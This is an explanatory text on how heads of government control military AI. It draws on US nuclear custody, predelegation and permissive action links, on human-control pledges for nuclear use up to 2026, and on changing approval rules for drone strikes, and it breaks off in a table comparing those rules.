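# How governments control military AI at the top of the executive

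## What executive control of military AI means

Executive control of military AI is the power of a head of state or government, with ministers and central staff, to set, check and reverse decisions about artificial intelligence in the armed forces. Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, propose targets, guide weapons, plan supplies and draft paperwork. No president or prime minister can make every decision this involves, so they keep some and leave the rest to commanders, officials, suppliers or machines. Governments faced the same problem earlier with nuclear weapons, drone strikes and cyber operations, and most of the vocabulary comes from those cases.

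The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and India each have to decide how much control over military AI to keep at the top of the executive. Comparing them requires care, because a leader can hold every legal power over a weapon and still have little influence over what happens with it.

### Legal authority and practical control

Civilian control is the rule that political leaders outside the armed forces have final authority over them. It overlaps with executive control but differs from it. A general who has seized the presidency may have executive control of every weapon in the country without any civilian control. A parliament exercises civilian control when it refuses to fund a weapon that the executive wants.

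The chain of command is the line of people through whom lawful orders pass, from the political leader to the unit that acts. In the United States it runs from the president through the civilian secretary of defense to the combatant commanders, according to *To Support and Defend* (2022), an open letter by thirteen former defense secretaries and chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Delegation is a standing grant of authority to a subordinate. It is usually called predelegation when a leader grants the authority in advance, for an emergency in which nobody may be able to reach the capital.

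Delegation does not in itself mean weak control. Feaver and Geers (2017) point out in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that for centuries naval commanders sailed with orders covering what to do when out of contact. In their account, a president who predelegates keeps legal authority but gives chosen commanders practical authority, under conditions as strict or loose as the president chooses. The problem arises when practical authority moves downward without the leader intending it.

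How far the line between civilian and military decisions should move is disputed. Many officers learn a model from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, in which civilians choose the wars and the budgets and soldiers decide how to fight. *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (Feaver and Kohn, 2021) argues that the line isn't fixed and that civilian leaders may move it. This matters for AI because a setting that looks like an engineering choice, such as the confidence score at which software labels a vehicle hostile, also determines how many mistaken strikes a government will accept.

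Control requires more than the right to draw the line. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain, 2020) cites the political scientist Lindsay Cohn's three conditions for control: civilians must have the institutions and authority to issue orders, they must be free of undue influence when deciding what to order, and subordinates must obey. A constitution can supply the authority but can do little about the rest.

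Time is the most obvious obstacle. Feaver and Geers trace nuclear predelegation to the speed of an attack, the chance of surprise and the specialised technology, and they find all three in cyber conflict too. Cyber damage is often complete before even a local commander has collected evidence. They therefore suggest that the cyber counterpart of predelegation may be automated authority, in which a machine responds under rules that people wrote earlier. An autonomous weapon likewise uses physical force under rules written in advance. *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats human control of fighting at machine speed as a more fundamental problem than any single dispute over what rules AI should follow.

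Politicians' lack of technical expertise is hard to fix. Feaver and Geers observe that a politician who knows no aerodynamics can still give sensible guidance about an air strike, but one who is confused about hacking could make a bad decision about a cyber response. AI is probably more like hacking in this respect. A minister can grasp a bomb's blast radius from a single number, but the error rate of target-recognition software changes with the terrain, the weather and the enemy's camouflage, so a figure from the test range may be misleading.

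### Subordinates with aims of their own

The remaining obstacles, poor information and subordinates who want something else, are what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a house owner, hires an agent, such as a builder, who knows more about the work and has different interests. *Armed Servants* (Feaver, 2003) applies the idea to politicians and soldiers. Both want a secure country, but they may disagree about the means, and the soldiers know far more about what they themselves are doing. In this theory, officers' obedience depends on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish departures from instructions.

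The theory calls such a departure "shirking", which is slightly misleading because an officer can shirk by working hard at the wrong thing. Few cases involve open defiance. The historian Richard Kohn, quoted by Blankshain, lists quieter methods: framing the alternatives, tailoring the advice, predicting nasty consequences, leaking, appealing to friends in the legislature, or carrying out a decision so as to defeat its purpose. With AI, for example, an official who wants a targeting system in service can show the minister a trial in clear weather and present falling behind a rival as the only alternative.

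Monitoring is the obvious remedy, but the harder it is, the less closely a principal will watch, as the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains in its summary of the theory. Information technology makes monitoring easier, but Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, expected commanders who felt their autonomy disappearing to bargain harder over the resources a president would commit. The political scientist Risa Brooks found a worse effect in the planning for Iraq after the 2003 invasion. Civilians dominated, but in Blankshain's summary, their heavy oversight cut short the dialogue with officers and narrowed the advice that reached them. Because this is a single war in which civilians and officers already distrusted each other, it is better evidence that intrusive monitoring can backfire than that it usually does.

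In *Right or Wrong?* (2025), Feaver still judged the theory sound but gave more weight than before to norms and trust, above all to the norm that elected civilians "have the right to be wrong". Officers who accept this norm carry out a lawful policy they think foolish, even when no one is checking.

Punishment and professional norms are hard to apply to software because a program has no career to lose and has sworn no oath. A government can discipline only the people who built it, approved it or switched it on. This is a practical reason for keeping named commanders accountable for what AI does under their command. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, defends that approach in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz, 2026).

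### Positive and negative control

Positive control is assurance that a weapon or system will act when properly ordered, and negative control is assurance that it will not act without a proper order. Nuclear planners call the tension between the two the always/never problem, and it shaped decisions about who should have custody of nuclear weapons.

An invented case shows how the two pull against each other. A missile battery guards a city, and its launchers carry a lock that opens only with a code from the capital. The radio link to the capital is down one-fifth of the time. The commander, left alone, would fire at every real raid but also at 5 in every 100 false alarms, such as an airliner off course. The capital sees more radar and, when the link works, always judges correctly and in time. Over 100 real raids and 100 false alarms, three arrangements give these results:

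| Arrangement | Real raids the battery can answer | False alarms it fires on |
|---|---|---|
| Lock opens only with the code | 80 | 0 |
| No lock | 100 | 5 |
| Lock opens by itself when the link fails | 100 | 1 |

The lock gives perfect negative control but reduces positive control by a fifth. Removing it restores full positive control and weakens negative control. The self-opening lock, a mechanical form of predelegation, looks like the best of the three only if the link fails at random, which is the assumption behind its single mistaken launch. If the storm that cuts the radio also clutters the radar, the number of mistaken launches rises back towards 5. An enemy who learns the rule can also open the lock by jamming the link.

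Better equipment reduces the conflict. If the link failed only 2% of the time, the locked battery would answer 98 of 100 raids and still fire on no false alarms. But Feaver and Geers judge that hardening communications against every worst case would be prohibitively expensive, while predelegation is almost free. They also count civilian control as a third aim, which can conflict with the other two. For example, if only the head of government may send the code, that person's death can leave every battery unable to fire.

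A system fails safe if it cannot be used without word from the centre, and fails deadly if it can. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, an essay on nuclear command, control and communications, links the first design to "assertive" command and the second to "delegative" command, but argues that the two labels don't capture timing. He writes that every nuclear state hands over the ability to use its weapons at some point, whether or not it hands over the authority. Some do so in peacetime, others early in a crisis and others only deep in a war. Much of this is inference, since governments guard the details closely. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that letting lower commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes use more likely even when neither side has crossed a declared red line.

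An armed drone that loses its radio link presents the same choice on a smaller scale. It can turn back, or it can finish the attack using its own image recognition. But image recognition also creates a risk that a code lock does not prevent. A commander may properly order the drone's release, and the drone may then strike a bus that its software has classed as a missile launcher. Negative control over such a weapon has to include limits on what it may attack, where and for how long, as well as control over the order to launch.

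### Three kinds of military AI

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that debate about "military AI" goes wrong because critics attribute a fault in one type of system to all of them. The paper covers systems ranging from weapons to logistics and office administration. Three types of system matter most for control at the top of the executive.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Wood and colleagues distinguish between weapons that use AI only for the final approach to the target, weapons that run a whole engagement alone, and swarms that act in concert. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people still disagree about what the term covers, even with a standard definition available. Since no operator acts between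 activation and attack, political leaders have to exert control beforehand, by approving the design and limiting its use. The Pentagon's senior review of certain autonomous weapons is one example.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans for people to decide on. Armed forces have had such software since the 1970s, when it relied on hand-written decision trees; newer versions learn patterns from data. Palantir's MetaConstellation, an example given by Wood and colleagues, combines satellite, radar and other feeds and, according to the company, alerts users when conditions they have set are met. A person still decides, so the chain of command looks intact, but people tend to defer to a machine's suggestions (automation bias), and the way a system frames the options can steer their choice. A rule that "a human must approve" therefore gives little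 control if the human has twenty seconds and one recommendation. Controlling such a system means asking what the software leaves out, and whether officers have the time and standing to reject its advice.

Companies built general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, mainly for other customers. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, according to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security. Nguyen, a former AI official at the US National Security Agency, describes the government as a large customer for technology it did not design and cannot replicate. He says this raises the questions of who controls a model after delivery and who sets the limits on what it may do. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that because the state is legally responsible for military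 action, keeping a person "in the loop" is not enough if a supplier's settings determine the operational limits by default. In the terms used for the missile battery, a supplier that can switch a model off remotely has a form of negative control over it, which reduces the government's positive control.

One operation can involve all three kinds. A commercial language model may summarise reports for a targeting program, which then passes coordinates to an autonomous drone. Approving only the drone would leave the language model and the targeting program unexamined.

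### When leaders can step in, and through whom

Leaders can apply control at five stages. During development, they can fund a line of work or forbid it. At purchase, they can write conditions into the contract, including rights to test the system and to replace the supplier. At fielding, when units first receive the system, they can check whether it performs as promised. During use, they set the rules for particular operations and can suspend them. In a later review, they can establish what happened and who is responsible, as long as records were kept.

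Governments can control a military AI system more easily early on, but nobody yet knows how it will behave in war. Later they have better evidence, but by then units have trained with the system and commanders have come to rely on it. Working at only one stage is therefore risky, especially with general-purpose models, because a supplier's update can change a system that officials have already approved. In September 2025, a global commission of experts called for human responsibility across the life cycle, from design and testing to oversight in the field. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (2026), from the Canadian think tank CIGI, endorses the aim but likens advocating it to "screaming into the void".

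Leaders mostly act through councils and offices, whose names are a poor guide to their power. A deciding body can approve, refuse or stop something, while a coordinating body shares information and aligns plans but cannot refuse. In their open letter, the former defense secretaries and chairmen similarly distinguished the chain of command, which carries a president's orders, from the interagency process, which prepares options. Feaver and Kohn add that civilians outside that chain may ask the military for information if the president or secretary has given them the task, but may not issue orders.

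A coordinating body can still have great influence, because whoever prepares the options can leave one out. But if a commander or ministry ignores the body, it has to persuade somebody else to act. The practical test of control is whether the body could have stopped a project by saying no.

### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to any government's arrangements:

1. Who decides? The answer should be a person or a deciding body with the power to refuse, and it should cover delegated decisions as well as those the leader takes in person.
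2. At which stage? A minister who approves a budget line for drones has not approved a particular drone, still less a particular strike.
3. What are they told? Officials and commanders select what goes upward, and software increasingly does some of the selecting before them. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) describes AI as part of how forces acquire and filter the knowledge they act on. A leader may thus depend on an AI system for the very facts needed to judge it.
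4. Who can stop it? This calls for authority, a working technical means and enough time to use it. The person who can halt a system may be a head of government, a sergeant with a switch or an engineer at the company that supplied it.

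## Nuclear weapons in the United States: custody, launch authority and locks

The United States exploded its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and spent most of the next two decades working out how a president could control such weapons. The government had to decide who would hold them (custody) and who could order their use (launch authority), and it had to prevent anyone from firing one without an order. Congress dealt with custody in 1946, and the National Security Council dealt with launch authority in 1948. President Kennedy did not order coded locks until 1962, when the armed forces already held most of the arsenal and had spread part of it across Europe. Declassified documents now cover much of this history, although censors have blacked out many passages on who could fire which weapons.

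### Civilian custody under the Atomic Energy Act

The Army ran the project that built the first atomic bombs and still held the stockpile when the war ended. An early bill would have left officers with a large say in atomic energy, but many of the project's scientists campaigned against it. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act created the Atomic Energy Commission, led by five civilians, and gave it ownership of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. The armed forces had no right to atomic weapons, but the president could "from time to time" direct the commission to deliver some to them, according to a staff study by the National Security Council (1952). The Soviet Union, and later China, ran their bomb projects through special committees under senior political figures.

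The design of early nuclear bombs made civilian custody practical. The nuclear core was a separate part that a crew inserted shortly before use, and the casing could not produce a nuclear explosion without it. The commission could therefore keep the cores while the Air Force trained with the casings. An officer who wanted to use a bomb without an order would first have had to get its core from the commission.

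*Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Feaver's history of civilian control over American nuclear weapons, traces the always/never problem through these disputes. Civilian custody served "never" very well but "always" much less well, because after a surprise attack the Air Force would have had to collect the cores from civilians before it could fight. The services made this argument in 1948 when they asked for custody of the stockpile. Truman refused in July, a few weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, wrote in his diary that Truman told the officials present that the bomb "isn't a military weapon".

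### NSC-30 and the president's authority over use

The 1946 act covered the delivery of weapons to the armed forces but left open who would order an attack. In May 1948 Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the Army, asked for a formal study of whether the country should fight an atomic war at all, and which "agent or agency" of the government could authorise one. The National Security Council's staff answered that September that the decision would belong to the Chief Executive, "when he considers such decision to be required". *NSC-30, “United States Policy on Atomic Warfare”*, an entry in The President and the Bomb, an online collection of documents on nuclear command, reproduces the staff's report. The collection's editors think this may be the first report to formalise the president's unilateral authority over nuclear use.

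NSC-30 advised against deciding whether or when to use the bomb, on the grounds that the country had nothing to gain that would justify the risk of raising the question. Butterworth's State Department memorandum, *NSC Paper no. 30 on U.S. Policy on Atomic Warfare*, summarised the advice as preparing fully for prompt use but settling nothing yet about the time or circumstances. The National Security Council's draft of the paper, *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, also opposed any commitment that would deny the country the right to use atomic weapons before a working system of international control existed.

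NSC-30 therefore left the decision to the president alone and gave no criteria for making it. Some officials doubted that the president would be as free to decide as the paper implied. Allen (1948), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, warned that public opinion "might force the use of atomic weapons" against a president's inclination, because Americans would not accept casualties that a shorter war could avoid. In the Korean War soon afterward, more than 30,000 Americans died, but neither Truman nor Eisenhower used the bomb.

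### Custody passes to the armed forces

The Korean War undid civilian custody. In the summer of 1950 Truman let the Air Force move bombs without their cores to bases in Britain and the Pacific. In April 1951, fearing that the war might spread, he released nine complete weapons to the military. A general rule followed in September 1952, when Lay (1952), the executive secretary of the National Security Council, sent the departments *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons*. Under this rule, the Defense Department would hold the weapons stored abroad and as many at home as readiness required, and the Atomic Energy Commission would keep the rest.

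Eisenhower went much further. The 1956 paper *NSC 5602/1, "Basic National Security Policy"* made it national policy to "integrate nuclear weapons with other weapons" in the arsenal. Meanwhile, engineers began to seal the core inside the bomb, which made weapons quicker to use and left the Atomic Energy Commission with no separate part to hold back. The armed forces had most of the stockpile by the end of the decade, and President Johnson gave them the rest in 1967.

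Eisenhower kept all the legal powers that Truman had held in 1948. But officers now had complete weapons ready to fire, and only orders and discipline kept them from firing. In Feaver's terms, the country had moved from assertive towards delegative control, because "always" had come to matter more than "never" as the Soviet arsenal grew.

### Eisenhower's advance authority

A Soviet attack could kill the president before he ordered any reply, so Eisenhower authorised commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, a practice called predelegation. He made the first such decisions in the mid-1950s, for the air defence of the United States (Burr, 2001). He signed a broader authorisation in May 1957 and approved detailed instructions to commanders in late 1959. The public had no documentary proof until the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, published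 *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

A February 1957 draft of the instructions, summarised in The President and the Bomb's *“Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons” (Draft)*, allowed a commander to use only the number and size of weapons that the situation required, and only against necessary military targets. The commander also had to report to the president at once. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, planners in 1959 mainly had in mind a nuclear first strike on the United States after which "immediate communications have become impossible" between the president and defence officials.

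The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, turned this into orders for particular commands. Their *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* went to Strategic Air Command, which flew the long-range bombers. It applied when officers had authenticated a nuclear attack by procedures the president had approved and nobody could reach the Joint Chiefs. Their *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* added that the commander must respect agreements with host countries and warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached the target. The operational limits in both documents remain largely secret.

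Eisenhower had respectable reasons, since an enemy who knew that killing the president would prevent retaliation had a motive to try it. The National Security Archive concludes that presidents accepted "almost automatic" nuclear use against incoming bombers while trying to prevent impulsive use elsewhere. But these limits existed only on paper. A commander who wrongly believed that Washington had been destroyed could break them, and nothing in the weapon would stop him. In January 1961, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate who faced a serious Russian attack and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war.

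Kennedy and Johnson nevertheless seem to have kept the instructions. In October 1968 Johnson's advisers told him that if he died or disappeared during an attack, the standing orders still called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was small or accidental. Johnson approved a change. A serious error in predelegated orders can thus go unnoticed for years, because the orders are not carried out in peacetime.

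### Weapons in Europe and Kennedy's order for locks

Complete American nuclear weapons reached Britain in September 1954 and West Germany in March 1955, according to *Where They Were* (1999), in which Norris, Arkin and Burr reconstructed the deployments from a declassified Pentagon history. By 1960 some of the bombs hung under allied aircraft, with allied pilots ready to take off at short notice. The United States had legal custody of these bombs, but in practice that could amount to an American sentry beside the runway.

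Members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked whether the country had legally "lost possession" of the bombs on allied aircraft, according to the National Security Archive. They also feared that front-line commanders would fire their weapons to avoid losing them to an advancing enemy, and recommended moving the weapons back from the front. Kennedy wondered whether the arrangements "actually conformed to law". He and Bundy stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way, according to the Archive.

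A task force under General Earle Partridge was less worried and judged the safeguards adequate for weapons under American control, though it wanted more protection against seizure of those assigned to allied forces. It also pointed to an existing order that barred commanders from firing, or even making final preparations to fire, without specific authority from the American commander in Europe. The officials who wanted locks were worried about people who would not obey such an order, including an ally "seizing a weapon" and somebody making a "psychotic attempt to fire one".

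A permissive action link is a coded switch inside the weapon. Unless someone enters the right code, the arming circuit stays open and the weapon cannot produce a nuclear explosion. A thief could still carry the weapon off and might eventually defeat the lock, but would need time and expertise. The link cannot stop a foolish order from the president, who controls the codes. It is also not designed to protect against accidents such as a fire or a crash, which engineers had to deal with separately.

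Kennedy gave the order on 6 June 1962 in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). It committed the government to buy the devices for every nuclear weapon then with NATO commands and any sent to them later. The order covered American as well as allied forces, so he was treating unauthorised use as a risk among American troops too. He chose from options that his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out a week earlier, with completion dates and installation costs for each.

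The President and the Bomb's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* shows that in March 1963 the White House was still trying to speed up work on the locks. That August, according to The President and the Bomb's *Permissive link for Minuteman*, officials put off a decision on similar locks for the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States, until they had a feasibility report. Missile submarines operated without such locks throughout the Cold War.

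Even when a lock worked, its users could resist it. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' unlocking codes to a row of zeros until 1977, so that a missing code could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the command had in practice removed a lock that the president still had in law.

### At least eight years without effective locks

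The length of the delay depends on the start date. March 1963 is a cautious end date, because the programme would probably not have needed the highest national priority if engineers had already finished.

| Starting point | To Kennedy's order, June 1962 | To top priority for the locks, March 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete weapons pass to the military, April 1951 | 11 years 2 months | 11 years 11 months |
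| Complete weapons in Britain, September 1954 | 7 years 9 months | 8 years 6 months |
| Complete weapons in West Germany, March 1955 | 7 years 3 months | 8 years |
| Eisenhower's detailed predelegation instructions, late 1959 | about 2½ years | about 3¼ years |

For the weapons in West Germany, the gap was at least eight years. During about the last three of those years, commanders also had detailed advance authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. An officer might therefore have had a complete weapon and standing permission to use it under certain conditions, with no device to enforce those conditions.

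The coup in Turkey shows how American nuclear weapons abroad could have been seized. According to the reconstruction in *Where They Were*, the weapons had been in Turkey since February 1959, and Turkish officers overthrew their government in May 1960. Nobody is known to have tried to take the weapons. If a faction had tried, the obstacle would have been American guards on a base in a country whose army had just taken power.

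Kennedy's behaviour in the Cuban missile crisis suggests that he did not trust the existing arrangements. In October 1962, four months after he ordered the locks, he worried that crews in Turkey and Italy might fire their American Jupiter missiles if the Soviet Union attacked them. The Joint Chiefs told the American custodians to destroy or disable the weapons if anyone tried to fire them without Kennedy's authorisation.

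The same crisis produced a false alarm in air defence, the area where presidents had first granted advance authority. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan describes how a guard at an airfield in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder. The resulting sabotage alarm spread to other bases. At one in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The pilots would still have needed a target before firing, but the episode shows how a fault can move armed crews towards action before anyone senior knows about it.

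No unauthorised nuclear explosion took place in those years, so defenders of the old arrangements can fairly say that orders, guards and discipline worked. But this is weak evidence that they were good enough, because the dangerous combination of a war or coup and a loss of communications never arose around these weapons. Kennedy knew of this record and still asked Congress for extra money to buy locks.

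### The rule that people decide on nuclear use

Governments have carried one rule directly from nuclear control to AI, namely that people must decide on nuclear use.

In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, Britain promised to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons, whatever AI its strategic systems used. In July the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, in a working paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Pentagon made a similar commitment in its Nuclear Posture Review in October, to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions both to start and to end nuclear use.

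Getting other governments to join was harder. The United States put similar language into a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, then removed it from the version that other states endorsed that November. A conference in Seoul restored the idea in September 2024, in a document that about 60 countries supported but China did not. Two months later, in Lima, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", the first such statement the two countries had made together. The statement has no means of verification and covers only the decision to use the weapons.

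The strictest US rule on keeping humans involved in nuclear decisions was in a framework that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), Biden's October 2024 directive on AI in national security. According to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, the framework forbade agencies to use AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Agencies could get waivers for some of the framework's other requirements, but not for this one.

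Congress passed a weaker rule that December, in section 1638 of the annual defence authorisation act. The text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Those safeguards include the checks on messages from command authorities and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the section, presents it as ensuring that final authorisation stays with people. That reading is generous, because the section contains no outright ban or penalty, and it protects the human steps that follow a president's decision more clearly than it protects the decision itself.

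President Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June 2026, just over 19 months after Biden issued it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced it "and associated guidance". That phrase is most naturally read to include the framework, and so the ban that allowed no waivers. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), Trump rescinded NSM-25 because it was outdated and burdened the adoption of AI.

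The public text of the new memorandum has no rule on nuclear launch. It requires AI systems to be controllable and defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals". That definition arguably excludes machines, but it is a weak basis for a launch rule. Trump ordered a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and outsiders cannot tell whether it restores the prohibition.

| Commitment | What people must control | Standing after June 2026 |
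|---|---|---|
| British AI strategy, June 2022 | Nuclear weapons, politically and at all times | British policy, which NSPM-11 cannot change |
| US, British and French paper, July 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Political pledge; NSPM-11 does not withdraw it |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same, for starting and ending use | Earlier administration's policy; NSPM-11 does not mention it |
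| NSM-25 framework, October 2024 | The same, with no waivers | Ended with NSM-25, on the natural reading |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement; NSPM-11 does not mention it |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | Actions that carry out the president's decision | Law in force |

The statute survived because a president cannot repeal an act of Congress by memorandum. The executive lost its only unwaivable prohibition and, with it, the clearest domestic protection for the information on which a president would act. Section 1638 encourages the use of AI in early-warning networks, with a general caution about risk. There are good reasons to want better warning, but relying on a single AI assessment could make false alarms harder to catch. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the North American air defence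 command and showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly, saw nothing, and called off the alert. If one AI system had combined all those feeds into a single assessment, the officers might have had no independent source to check, and they would have had less chance of being right even though a human was still in the loop.

Some members of Congress want a firmer law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would prohibit AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. On 8 December the Senate Armed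 Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated between the two chambers, but Congress had not yet enacted it.

No government has announced a plan to let AI launch nuclear weapons, so supporters of a rule against it give up little. The rule also came earlier than the locks on nuclear weapons did. Kennedy ordered those after thousands of weapons had left civilian hands, whereas governments have ruled out automated launch before anyone is known to have adopted AI for it. Automated launch is still plausible, since the Soviet Union built a partly automated system for retaliation, known as Perimeter, in the 1980s.

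### How far the nuclear analogy fits AI

Scholars disagree about how much nuclear history can teach about governing AI beyond this one rule. Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than any weapon, because it is an enabling technology with many uses. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Lauren Kahn, repeats the point and favours rules for particular sectors and uses over a single regime modelled on nuclear non-proliferation.

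The history of custody supports them. Civilian control in 1946 relied on a scarce material that one agency could own, count and store. AI has no equivalent of the removable core. A model is a file that anyone who has it can easily copy without the original going missing. The government also does not own the best models. Private contractors worked on the bomb too, but the state owned the material and the finished weapon. In 2026, the White House was telling agencies to use contracts to make sure that no company could disable an AI system the armed forces relied on, an assurance the Atomic Energy Commission never had to seek from its suppliers.

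The locks used on nuclear weapons can be only partly adapted to military AI. Because an autonomous drone is a physical object, its makers can build in a coded switch that prevents unauthorised release. A program that ranks targets is harder to lock usefully, because its rankings can mislead an authorised user as easily as a thief.

In *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), AI governance scholar Matthijs Maas defends a limited comparison between nuclear weapons and military AI. He argues from nuclear history that norms and communities of experts can slow the spread of a military technology even when states have strong reasons to want it. This argument does not depend on uranium being scarce. He also concludes from nuclear accidents that complex systems fail in ways their operators cannot foresee, so a promise of meaningful human control may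 be largely inadequate.

Feaver and Geers make the more useful comparison for a head of government. Their work on cyber conflict draws on how presidents assigned authority over nuclear weapons, rather than on the control of nuclear materials. Eisenhower's instructions, for example, specified which commanders could act, in what emergency and on what proof of attack, and limited the weapons and targets. They also required a report to the president and allowed for the recall of bombers. A minister could make the same demands of the designers of an autonomous air-defence system, regardless of who wrote the software or how many copies exist.

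Horowitz and Kahn's objection still applies here, because military AI involves far more decisions than nuclear launch does. A president can reserve the nuclear launch decision for himself because he expects never to order a launch. If software proposed 500 conventional targets a day, a leader who spent five minutes on each would need almost 42 hours to review them. Leaders will therefore have to delegate most authority over military AI to subordinates in advance. The closest nuclear precedent is Eisenhower's predelegation, including the orders that nobody corrected until 1968.

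## Drone strikes and cyber operations: how presidents tightened and loosened approval

Drone strikes and offensive cyber operations arise often, unlike the emergency that nuclear predelegation prepared for, which never came. Each one raises the question of who may approve it. Barack Obama kept much of that power in or near the White House. Donald Trump shifted it to the Pentagon and its commanders. Joe Biden took some of it back for drone strikes, and Trump loosened the strike rules again in 2025.

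### Four sets of rules for drone strikes

The rules applied to strikes on suspected terrorists outside "areas of active hostilities", the government's term for places it treats as war zones. According to a leaked study described in CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, a strike in Yemen or Somalia in 2011 and 2012 needed the approval of seven decision-makers, including the president, and any one of them could block it.

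In May 2013, Obama set out a standing procedure in the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets*. An agency, in practice the Pentagon or the CIA, first drew up an operational plan that stated its aims, legal basis, the aircraft it might use and how long the authority would last. The plan went to lawyers, then to the deputy heads of the national security departments, then to the heads themselves (the "principals"), and finally to the president for a decision. The agency could then nominate named people as targets under the plan. Its head could approve a name only if the relevant principals all agreed and the president knew about it. If the principals disagreed, or if the target was American, the president decided.

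The agency needed a lawful target, near certainty that the right person was there, and near certainty that no non-combatant would be hurt. The person had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. If a fleeting opportunity called for a departure from the plan, the agency still had to go to the president.

In 2017, Trump replaced this procedure with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets*. Agencies submitted "operating principles" that could cover one operation or a persistent campaign and had to specify the level at which strikes would be approved. The president still had to approve action against a terrorist group not already on the approved list, and in some other cases that are partly redacted. Otherwise, the deputies could decide if nobody disagreed. Commanders in the field could then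 choose their attacks within those principles (Gulf News, *Trump's secret rules for drone strikes outside war zones disclosed*).

Trump also dropped Obama's requirement that the individual target pose an imminent threat. Membership of a group that was fighting the United States could be enough. He kept the requirement of near certainty that non-combatants would not be harmed, but let agencies propose variations "where necessary".

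Biden suspended the 2017 rules when he took office, according to Common Dreams (2021). In 2022 he issued his own, the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*. A senior defence official told CBS News that Biden's policies were "carbon copies" of Obama's, but Biden's written rules were tighter in one respect. They required the president to approve every person named as a target, whereas Obama's had let agency heads approve names that no principal opposed. Neither president's rules required him to approve each strike as it happened. Under Biden's, a name stayed approved until the next annual review, and an agency could act against that person whenever the country plan's conditions were met.

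The 2025 change is known only from press reports. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive for US Africa Command. It let senior officers order strikes without White House approval if the target already had an official terrorist designation, according to Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*. Lamothe, in *Pentagon relaxes rules on airstrikes, raids, officials say*, also reported that many strikes and raids could be approved at lower levels. CBS News could not determine whether other commands had received the same directive.

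| Rules | Who approved | Certainty required | Reports to the White House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | President for plans; agency head for names if principals were unanimous, otherwise president | Near certainty about the target and about non-combatants | Within 48 hours of a strike |
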